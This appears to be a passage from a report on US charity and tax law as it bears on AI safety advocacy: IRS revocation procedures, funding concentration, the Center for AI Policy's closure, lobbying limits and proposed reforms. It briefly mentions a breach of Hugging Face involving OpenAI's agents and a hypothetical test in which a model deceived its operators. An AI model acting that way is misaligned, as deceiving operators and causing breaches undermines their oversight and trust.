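The IRS can revoke the exemption of a charity that breaks the law. In June, six House members had asked the Treasury to revoke the Southern Poverty Law Center's exemption, citing an indictment that accused it of secretly funding hate groups. The IRS could examine that allegation regardless of its view of the charity's politics. But according to the Post's sources, officials also wanted to finish much of the crackdown before the midterm elections, a deadline unrelated to whether any charity broke the law.

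Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock wrote to Bessent and the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, on September 2. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they warned that the plan might violate section 7217 of the tax code. This section makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, the Treasury secretary and certain other officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general.

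Section 7217 allows officials to set general priorities. Bessent could tell the IRS to look harder at charities with foreign funding, but he couldn't normally ask it to audit PauseAI US. The section makes an exception for written requests by the Treasury secretary that follow from a change in tax policy. It doesn't cover members of Congress, so they can name the charities they want the IRS to investigate. Republicans on the Ways and Means Committee referred the Middle East Children's Alliance to the agency on September 25.

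The senators asked for the blueprint by September 15, but as members of the minority party they couldn't force the Treasury to hand it over. In April, two House Democrats sent the IRS sixteen questions about political targeting, and they had received no answers by September 1, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett (2026). Bisignano had earlier told Ways and Means that he was "100 percent" committed to an IRS that doesn't choose its targets for political reasons. Protect Democracy, a legal group, had already sued the Treasury and the IRS over the alleged targeting.

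### Attacks on effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of its supporters work on AI safety. In mid-September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" online. Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit fears about AI before they lead to legislation.

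Later that month, a memo against the movement circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The memo names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the movement's network, and notes that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. She has said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother denies being a member.

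These attacks were political statements and did not directly affect anyone's tax status. If the president or Bessent then asked the IRS to audit a particular AI safety funder, section 7217 would apply.

### Who pays for warnings about AI

The critics have a better argument about where the money comes from. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argues that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research through a $36 million grant. Redwood is a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

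The connection doesn't show that Redwood's findings were wrong, and other researchers can check them. But a reader would want to know about it, just as OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics' backers owned shares in its rivals. Concentrated funding also makes agreement between groups less convincing, because a legislator learns less from ten organisations calling for the same law if one funder chose all ten.

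Funders who own shares in AI companies can have a reason to play down the risks rather than exaggerate them, because strict regulation could reduce the value of their shares. Stan reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. A group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to go easy on the companies being listed.

A charity that gets most of its money from one donor can keep its tax exemption, though it may have to follow the rules for private foundations. It can choose to publish its donors' shareholdings, but tax law doesn't require this.

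### How the IRS revokes a charity's status

No official can revoke an exemption by announcing it. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) describes three stages:

1. **Examination.** The IRS audits the charity's records and activities. Its own rules require it to select charities impartially and examiners to judge them only on the law.
2. **Appeal.** If the examiner proposes revocation, the charity normally has 30 days to take the case to the IRS's independent appeals office.
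3. **Court.** After a final decision to revoke, the charity has 90 days to challenge it in the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington.

The process can take years. A charity generally can't sue to stop the audit, because federal law restricts lawsuits that interfere with tax collection. It keeps its exemption during the audit and appeal, but the IRS can backdate a revocation and demand tax for earlier years. If the charity goes to court and loses, individual donors can still deduct up to $1,000 each for gifts they made during the case.

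Without an exemption, an organisation pays the 21% corporate tax on its profits. The Post calculated that the Soros network would have owed $163.6 million for 2024, but the Southern Poverty Law Center only about $354,000. The example group would owe little or nothing, but it would lose its donors' tax deductions and its easy access to foundation grants.

An audited group could also lose a lot of money before any ruling. If its lawyers charged $600 an hour and spent 500 hours on the audit and appeal, the bill would be $300,000, as much as the group may spend on lobbying in a year. Its staff would have to find years of records and answer questions about them. Some donors might wait for the result before giving again, and insurers might raise their prices or refuse to cover the group, as they did with The Midas Project after only a subpoena.

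*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026) suggests practical steps nonprofits can take to prepare for an investigation. Good lobbying records are especially useful to an AI charity. In June 2026 the House Oversight Committee raised concerns that the State Democracy Defenders Fund had lobbied more than a 501(c)(3) is allowed to, and asked the fund for internal documents. A charity that has made the 501(h) election could answer such an accusation with its spending figures.

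## Do the limits change what AI work is funded, and where?

Charity law makes it harder to raise money for lobbying on AI than for research. But funders support much less advocacy than the law allows, so their own doubts about advocacy probably explain more of the funding gap than the law does. The law has less effect on where AI governance groups work, except in countries such as India and China that restrict foreign money.

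### The claim that advocacy is short of money

Some AI safety donors argue on the Effective Altruism Forum that research charities have plenty of money while 501(c)(4)s have far too little. They say that a handful of institutions supply most of the field's money, and that tax rules steer many of them toward charities. They conclude that an individual can achieve more by giving to a 501(c)(4), even though the gift is not tax-deductible.

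The research charities usually cited as examples are FAR.AI, which raised over $30 million in 2025, and Redwood Research, which received a grant of $36.6 million. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $100 million.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap. The companies' total covers all their federal lobbying, whether or not it concerned AI. OpenAI spent about $3 million. The $310,000 is one group's spending on one activity in one year, whereas a research grant can pay for everything a charity does for several years.

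FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), confirms the total and names five main supporters. Most of the money came from one of them, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). It recommended $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's description of the grant. Part of the grant pays for a new governance team, which will work with policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU.

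The Redwood figure matches the $36 million grant that Stan reported. According to Open Philanthropy, an earlier $10.7 million grant to Redwood covered 18 months.

The same funder also pays for a good deal of policy work:

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy think tank | $11.5 million over two years | Longterm Wiki |
| GovAI | Research on AI governance | $2.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
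| Palisade Research | Studies of dangerous AI abilities | $2.1 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Policy think tank | $1.5 million over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Safe AI Forum | AI policy | $1.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Good Ancestors | Advocacy for policy measures in Australia | $582,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |

The think tank at the top of the table gets about $5.8 million a year, more than half of what FAR.AI gets. A forum writer who searched for the word "policy" counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but a reader soon named several more.

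None of the groups in the table is a 501(c)(4). The forum argument is therefore stronger for lobbying than for advocacy in general, much of which charities are allowed to do.

### How much goes to lobbying groups

In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, Williams (2025) estimates that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants pay for direct advocacy, the kind of work that 501(c)(4)s do. Allowing for unlisted grants, Williams is 90% confident that the true share is between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5%, which would be about $20 million of an estimated $800 million a year. Under a broader definition of advocacy, the share might be 5% to 15%.

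Grant lists are a poor guide to lobbying money because 501(c)(4)s don't have to name their donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 to Public First Action's political committee, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some contributions private "seems pretty standard" (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*). Some funders also warn that they might not publish political grants.

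The estimate also predates the 2026 election campaign. Anthropic alone had given Public First Action $40 million by November, twice what Williams thought the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year. Tax law had hardly changed since the estimate. The gift fits the theory that charity law leaves lobbying to companies and rich individuals, but it also shows that such donors can quickly provide the missing money when they want to.

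Williams estimates that about 38% of American giving passes through channels that often can't fund 501(c)(4)s: 19% through foundations, 18% through donor-advised funds and about 0.5% through companies that match employees' gifts. Williams calls the estimate very rough. It also overstates the legal barrier, because foundations and donor-advised funds can still pay for a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work.

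National averages also matter little in a field with so few donors, where one organisation's preferences can look like an effect of the law. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, more than two thirds of the total for the funders it lists.

That organisation can already pay for lobbying through its Action Fund, which spent $77.5 million in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. The money went to many causes besides AI, but the total is almost four times Williams's estimate for direct advocacy on AI safety. Money already in Good Ventures can't be used for lobbying, but its donors can give new money to the Action Fund if they forgo the tax deduction.

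### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) in Washington that asked Congress to pass strict AI safety laws. Four volunteers started it in June 2023, and by January 2025 it had ten staff. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block the release of any system whose audit it found inadequate.

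In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, published an appeal for money. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. It reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, although none of those bills passed.

CAIP couldn't have done this work as a charity, because it existed to get laws passed and had endorsed two candidates for Congress. Even without those problems, a charity of its size that had made the 501(h) election could have spent only $230,000 a year on lobbying. CAIP's two lobbyists would have used up about $300,000 at its average staff cost, not counting the time of the people who supported them.

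CAIP's legal form also cost it some money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and had previously supported CAIP, announced that it would limit its funding of 501(c)(4)s. Another donor had pledged money for a sister charity, but the IRS had not yet processed the paperwork. These were two of CAIP's five remaining hopes for a large grant that year.

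But CAIP had been a 501(c)(4) in 2024 too, when fundraising was easy. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours and raising a year's pay for that person took one. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Its legal form hadn't changed, so that can't explain most of the fall, though SFF's new limit may have made it worse.

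Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and at least five other funders had turned CAIP down. According to Green-Lowe, some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. None of them gave specific criticisms of its work.

CAIP shut down later that year. Williams, who had worked there, at first blamed funders' opposition to advocacy. But several people who knew the funders said CAIP's own problems mattered more, and Williams came to give them more weight. CAIP had hired too fast and put people in roles that didn't suit them, and two members of the founding team had left early. Other AI advocacy groups didn't appear to be struggling for money in the same way.

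One closure is too little evidence to establish how the law affects a whole field, especially when most of what is known about it comes from former staff. The funders may have had reasons they didn't want to share with the group they rejected.

### Why funders hesitate

Funders worry that advocacy can do lasting harm. A failed research project usually wastes only money, but a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, since Congress rarely repeals a law in full. Some funders also fear that a weak group will use up the little time legislators have for the subject. Williams thinks these risks justify a higher standard for advocacy grants, though not one as high as funders now apply.

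Reputation is another concern for donors. A government-relations professional who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal wrote that critics had publicly tied AI advocacy groups to their funders, making federal policy work riskier for well-known donors. The writer didn't know whether this had affected CAIP. This risk would apply to a charity as much as to a 501(c)(4), because press coverage can embarrass donors to either.

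Funders' choices can change under the same rules. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a grant of $552,500 to a right-leaning think tank for "policy research and advocacy" on AI safety. Its later *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records a final $423,500 for the same kind of work. Charity law allowed both grants, so it doesn't explain why the support ended.

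There may also be too few advocates to fund. Williams estimates that AI governance has three to five researchers for every advocate. More than ten fellowships train AI safety researchers, but none trained people specifically for advocacy when Williams wrote. Most advocates have at least ten years' experience, so it's hard for a newcomer to earn the trust that funders want. Years of low funding could have caused the shortage, and grant totals can't show which came first.

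The plans of two large funders differ in focus and size. According to the bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation will probably give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, mainly for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, but SFF expects to give only $20 million to $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it could fund more work on AI legislation if it wanted to.

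Interest in policy seems to be growing despite the limits, and this has not required a new tax law. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving was hiring for jobs in Washington on American AI policy. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, partly because other funders have started large grant programmes in areas including policy, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

Comparing 501(c)(4)s with charities that campaign would be a good test of the legal explanation. If the law were the main obstacle, the charities should find money much more easily. One donor on the forum says most of these charities are short of money too, naming PauseAI and Palisade among others. But Palisade received the $2.1 million in the table above, so the evidence is mixed.

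### Legal freedom that charities don't use

Spending on AI lobbying could grow a lot without any new 501(c)(4)s. A research charity that spends $10 million a year and has made the 501(h) election may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, more than twice what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2025. Ten such charities could spend $6.5 million without owing any tax, and private foundations could cover the cost through general support.

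In 2023, researchers surveyed American charities for Independent Sector and found that only one in four had ever lobbied. In 2000, three in four had reported at least some lobbying, the researchers write in The Conversation. They believe misunderstanding of the rules is one reason for the decline.

The rules can't explain the decline, since the spending limits were the same in both years. A charity that has lobbied can't later become one that never has, so some of the decline must come from newer charities, differences between the two samples, or changes in what people remember or call lobbying. For example, a director who phones a senator about a bill may think of this as "education" and say the charity has never lobbied.

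The survey covers all kinds of charities, including hospitals, museums and food banks. An AI policy institute is more likely to have a lawyer who knows the rules, so it might lobby more than the average charity. But unlike a food bank, which has many small donors, it might depend on one cautious funder and so lobby less.

Charities can censor themselves even in countries without a spending limit, as some in England do. In Germany, DemoZ's long dispute with its tax office could easily make other groups more careful. But such cases can't show how many groups hold back, because groups rarely leave a record of what they chose not to say.

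Canada's 2018 reform offers the best chance to measure the effect of a limit. If the 10% rule had been limiting charities' political activity, those that had spent close to 10% on it should have increased their spending most after the reform. Charities that had never campaigned would be a useful comparison because they had never come near the limit. Researchers would still have to separate the reform's effects from those of the pandemic and the end of the government's audits.

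### Where the groups are

Most of the largest known grants come from the United States and go to American groups. Tax law gives American foundations a reason to fund domestic groups, because a grant to an American public charity needs no equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility.

For a large grant, however, the extra cost is small. A $1,750 fee for an equivalency determination is 0.07% of the $2.5 million grant to GovAI and 0.3% of the $582,000 grant to Good Ancestors. It equals about a week's pay for a researcher on $90,000 a year. Differences in salaries and rents between San Francisco and London or Sydney affect a budget far more.

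Small donors have a stronger reason to give at home, because they usually get no tax relief on a direct gift abroad. This encourages groups to open a branch in each country where they raise money. PauseAI's American and Dutch charities, for instance, would appear separately in a list of registrations even if the same people planned the work of both.

The groups themselves often have obvious reasons to be where they are:

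| Group | Location | Reason unrelated to tax |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Berkeley, California | AI companies and researchers are nearby |
| Center for AI Policy | Washington | It wanted to persuade Congress |
| GovAI | Britain | It grew out of research at Oxford |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | Many UN bodies have offices there |
| Good Ancestors | Australia | It wants to change Australian policy |

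CAIP was based in an expensive city because its lobbyists needed to meet congressional staff in person. When it offered lower salaries in 2024, Green-Lowe found that the candidates this attracted had "serious and obvious problems".

Freedom to campaign doesn't seem to attract much money either. Australia is the easiest place to register a charity that campaigns for an AI pause, yet over two years one funder gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States about 20 times as much as it gave Good Ancestors in Australia. ControlAI works from London, although a group with its aims can't be a charity there. The comparison with Australia isn't conclusive, because the country's strict rules on tax deductions might offset the appeal of its freedom to campaign.

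American charity law can affect whether a foreign group sets up as a nonprofit or a company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) recommends grants to nonprofits in most countries, but normally to companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere may have to accept stricter terms, such as a commitment to open-source development, because of "US charity laws and norms". Nonprofits applying to the fund's 2026 round needed charitable status or a host that had it. The three researchers in Nairobi could therefore apply through a fiscal sponsor, but if they started a company, it might have to accept the stricter terms.

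Addresses and grant lists can't show which groups never started because of the law, or which of several possible causes led a group to its location. London has AI companies, universities, a government AI institute and a familiar charity system, any of which could attract a new group. Changes in the law would give better evidence. For example, Britain stopped giving tax relief to foreign charities in April 2024. If several European AI groups had opened British branches soon afterwards while their work in Britain stayed the same, tax would be the likely reason.

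National borders limit funding most clearly in China. Chinese law bars foreign groups from funding political activities, and SFF won't recommend grants in countries that the United States has declared foreign adversaries. These limits apply even though China has leading AI companies and so many skilled researchers that talent alone would make it an obvious place to fund work on AI governance.

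## Should charitable money for advocacy be limited?

There is a good case for limiting how much lobbying the state subsidises, and a better one for keeping tax-deductible money out of elections. It is much harder to defend limits so vague that a charity can't tell whether it has broken them.

### The state need not pay for lobbying

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court compared a tax deduction to a cash grant covering part of the donor's gift. If top-bracket donors give the $300,000 that the example group may spend on lobbying, they save about $105,000 in tax. Other taxpayers, including those who oppose the bill, have to make up that amount.

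The case settled only what Congress may do. Taxation With Representation argued that charities could serve their purposes better if they lobbied more. The Court replied that "this may well be true," but left Congress to decide whether the extra lobbying was worth the cost. Congress had already let veterans' organisations use deductible gifts to lobby as much as they wanted.

Three of the justices thought the limit would be unconstitutional on its own, because a charity that lobbies too much loses the tax relief for all its work, including its research. They accepted the limit only because a charity can lobby through a sister 501(c)(4) organisation. This arrangement suits a large institute better than a group with three employees, for which a second organisation is a real expense.

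Congress could also withdraw the subsidy from lobbying alone. It has done this to businesses and trade associations, which used to receive a subsidy through the deduction for lobbying expenses, according to a Justice Department brief. A trade association now generally either tells its members what share of their dues went to lobbying, so that they don't deduct it, or pays a tax on that share. Under a similar rule for charities, a donor who gave $100,000 to a group that spends 10% of its budget on lobbying would deduct $90,000 and lose $3,500 of tax relief. The group wouldn't need a limit on its lobbying. The rule would be harder to apply to foundation grants, because the donor may have taken the deduction years before the foundation chose the grantee.

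Some scholars don't regard tax relief as a subsidy. *Flunking the Methodology Test* (2017) mentions theories that justify tax relief as efficient, or as a way of respecting donors' choices. Whichever theory is right, the deduction costs the Treasury money, and that is enough to justify some limit.

### Research that nobody acts on

A charity that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model may not make anyone safer until somebody acts on the finding. A developer might fix the flaw voluntarily, but if the fix delays a release, its competitors gain. When only a law would solve the problem, tax breaks that cover the research but not the lobbying may achieve little.

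This is a strong argument for allowing some lobbying, but American law already allows some, and the example group could pay two lobbyists within its limit. The argument is stronger for a group whose aim only a law could achieve, such as a statutory pause, because such a group may not qualify as a charity.

### Rich donors and political voice

Political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of private power that the public subsidises but can't hold to account. He also objects that the charitable deduction helps the richest donors most. Under the 2026 rules, a taxpayer in the 12% bracket who takes the standard deduction and gives $2,000 to an AI charity saves $120 in tax, or 6% of the gift. A top-bracket donor who gives $2 million can save close to $700,000, or almost 35%.

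Lobbying limits stop the tax system from adding to rich donors' political advantage, but they don't remove that advantage. Greg and Anna Brockman could give $25 million to a super PAC without a tax deduction. A tax credit at a single rate, like France's 66%, would more directly address the unequal relief that deductions give donors in different tax brackets.

Critics on both the left and the right want tighter rules for big philanthropy. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, JD Vance, now the vice president, proposed in 2021 that charities with endowments over $100 million should spend 20% of them each year or lose their status. The OpenAI Foundation would have to spend about $26 billion a year if the rule counted its stake in OpenAI. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, wants donors' names disclosed and stricter payout rules. The Roundtable replies that Vance and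 the institute mainly dislike the causes other people fund, and that Vance's rule would make foundations spend more on causes he opposes.

The Roundtable also points out that the Tappan brothers, rich philanthropists of the early 1800s, helped pay for the campaign against slavery. Private wealth can support a good cause before the public does, but the Tappans didn't need a tax deduction to do so, since they gave their money before the United States had an income tax.

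Leslie Lenkowsky, a scholar quoted by the Roundtable, suggests that people who dislike a donor's politics should start competing groups. This is difficult in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving supplies most of the known grant money.

### Public trust

Limits may also protect trust in charities. A legislator might trust a charity's tests of AI models because the charity takes no political side. If the charity spent half its budget lobbying for AI licensing, companies could more easily dismiss its results as propaganda.

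A spending limit is a poor way to protect public trust in charities. A cheap campaign can offend as many people as an expensive one, and a charity that depends on its reputation already has good reason to be careful. Protecting trust is a better argument for the ban on backing candidates, since an endorsement could alienate everyone who supports the other side. That wasn't the ban's original purpose, though. According to the Roundtable, Lyndon Johnson was aiming at two tax-exempt organisations that had supported his opponent in a primary.

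Canada and Australia let charities campaign without a spending limit. If this campaigning lowered public trust in charities, that would be good evidence for limits.

### When officials judge what is educational

*Big Mama Rag* was a feminist newspaper in Colorado that gave away most of its 2,700 monthly copies. The nonprofit that published it applied for charitable status in 1974, and the IRS refused. Officials told the nonprofit's lawyer that they could approve the application only if it agreed not to advocate that homosexuality was on a par with heterosexuality.

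Under a Treasury regulation, a group that advocates a viewpoint is educational only if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinions. A lower court ruled against the newspaper *Big Mama Rag* because its stance was too "doctrinaire". The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Big Mama Rag, Inc. v. United States* (1980), holding that the regulation's definition of "educational" was unconstitutionally vague.

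The judges found that the regulation didn't make clear who counted as an advocate. The IRS had taken "advocate" to mean "controversial", and had applied the test to only a few groups, all outside the political mainstream. The judges also rejected the government's attempts to separate facts from opinions, and appeals to the mind from appeals to the emotions. They wrote that a bumper sticker with a skull and the words "Smoking rots your lungs" is as educational as one that calls smoking hazardous to health.

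In 1986 the IRS responded with a "methodology test", which it uses to judge how a group argues instead of what it concludes. Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* lists four warning signs, any one of which normally means that a method isn't educational. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Warning sign | How an AI group might show it |
|---|---|
| Much of its material has no factual support | Its newsletter keeps predicting mass unemployment without giving evidence |
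| It distorts the facts | It presents a model's worst test result as typical |
| It relies heavily on inflammatory, disparaging language and strong emotion | Its videos call AI developers murderers, or safety researchers a doomsday cult |
| It ignores what its audience already knows | It gives schoolchildren technical test scores without explaining them |

The D.C. Circuit later commented favourably on this test in a case about a white supremacist group, though it didn't need the test to decide the case. In *Nationalist Movement v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, the Tax Court held that the test wasn't unconstitutionally vague.

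If one charity teaches that advanced AI could cause human extinction and another teaches that this fear is groundless, both can be educational under the methodology test as long as they argue from evidence. The IRS doesn't have to decide which is right. Neither charity has to present the other's case, and in 1980 the judges agreed that the regulation can't make a group present "views inimical to its philosophy".

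Deciding what counts as distortion is hard when experts disagree. The first charity might describe a test in which a model deceived its operators, but leave out that researchers designed it to provoke deception. An official who worries about AI might consider the omission minor, while a sceptical one might call it distortion. A charity can protect itself by citing its sources and reporting the main objections. A group that supported alternative schools passed the "full and fair" test partly because it shared its opponents' legal briefs and invited people who disagreed to write for its newsletter.

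The consequences of publishing one-sided material should also be proportionate. Under the lobbying rules, if a report that asks readers to support a bill is judged one-sided, its cost counts toward the charity's limit. But a group that relies on education as its purpose could lose its charitable status over a similar judgement. An AI group is safer if it also has a scientific or charitable purpose, because the regulation lets a charitable organisation try to change public opinion as long as it isn't an "action organization".

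Vague rules can also silence groups that the IRS never examines. The judges in *Big Mama Rag* (1980) warned, quoting the Supreme Court, that people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" when they can't see where it begins. In the *Freedom Path* case, the IRS relied on *Regan*, but the court held that *Big Mama Rag* was still good law and applied its stricter test for vagueness, according to Current Federal Tax Developments. Congress may therefore refuse to subsidise political work, but the rules must make clear which work is excluded.

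The Institute for Free Speech (2023), which opposes most regulation of political speech, argues that the IRS shouldn't police 501(c)(4)s at all. Gifts to them aren't deductible, so reclassifying them as political committees would bring in little tax. This argument doesn't apply to charities, whose donors do get a deduction. But clear rules matter for both charities and 501(c)(4)s when politicians ask the IRS to investigate their opponents, as House Republicans did in 2026 with groups opposing data centres.

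### What companies spend

AI companies can't deduct most of their lobbying costs. After tax, a company pays $100 for $100 of lobbying, compared with $79 for $100 of a deductible expense such as wages. A top-bracket donor pays about $65 for $100 of lobbying by a charity. The tax system therefore treats a charity's lobbying more generously than a company's, but only up to a limit that companies don't face.

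Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than a year earlier. In the second quarter, six of the companies together paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress.

AI developers are quickly increasing their lobbying spending. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO and Issue One seem to count spending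 differently, so their totals can't be added together.

Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. At that rate, Meta takes about 16 days to spend $1 million, the most a charity can spend on lobbying in a year under the 501(h) election.

These totals cover much more than AI regulation. Meta also lobbied on children's safety and energy, and OpenAI on copyright. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although the head of one AI safety group told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the 2026 elections, super PACs that supported regulation outspent their opponents.

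Charity law doesn't cause most of the gap in lobbying spending between AI companies and advocacy groups. A 501(c)(4) such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund can lobby without limit, as Meta can, but still spends far less.

The comparison supports a higher limit for large charities, since $1 million in 1976 would be worth more than $5 million today. It doesn't justify removing the limit, because companies lobby without a subsidy. A cap on companies' lobbying spending would probably be unconstitutional, since the First Amendment protects lobbying.

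Tighter disclosure rules for companies would be more realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, on subjects that included export controls, children's safety online, defence contracts and the Census Bureau's budget. Its report gives one total for all of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on any particular AI bill.

### Three ways to change the rules

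The table compares the present American limits with three alternatives.

| Rule | Most a $3 million charity could spend on lobbying | Most a $50 million charity could spend | What officials would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(h) election | $300,000 | $1 million | What counts as lobbying |
| Flat limit of 10% | $300,000 | $5 million | What counts as lobbying |
| Canada's purpose test | $3 million | $50 million | Whether the lobbying serves a charitable purpose |
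| Disclosure instead of limits | $3 million | $50 million | Whether the charity's reports are complete |

A percentage limit is the easiest rule for a charity to follow, but it doesn't end disputes about what counts as advocacy, as Canada's old 10% limit showed.

Canada's present test fits the argument that research may be useless without advocacy, but it would subsidise any amount of lobbying. Suppose the founder of an AI company gave $50 million to a health charity that lobbied against AI regulation, on the grounds that faster progress would cure diseases. Under a Canadian-style test in the United States, the charity might be able to spend all of it on lobbying, and the founder could save up to $17.5 million in tax. Congress had a similar worry in 1934, that groups would use deductible gifts to lobby for their members' private interests.

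Disclosure would at least show the public who paid for such a campaign. The Philanthropy Roundtable calls donor privacy "sacrosanct", and OpenAI's subpoenas show why a small group's supporters might want it. Requiring disclosure only of gifts above $100,000 for lobbying would protect most donors' privacy, but taxpayers would still subsidise the campaign.

The best choice for the United States is probably to keep a numerical limit, raise the $1 million maximum and require disclosure of the largest gifts for lobbying. Congress could also apply the 501(h) rules automatically, so that charities wouldn't have to file a form to avoid the vague 1934 test. This would help small groups more than a higher maximum, which makes no difference to a charity that spends less than $17 million a year.
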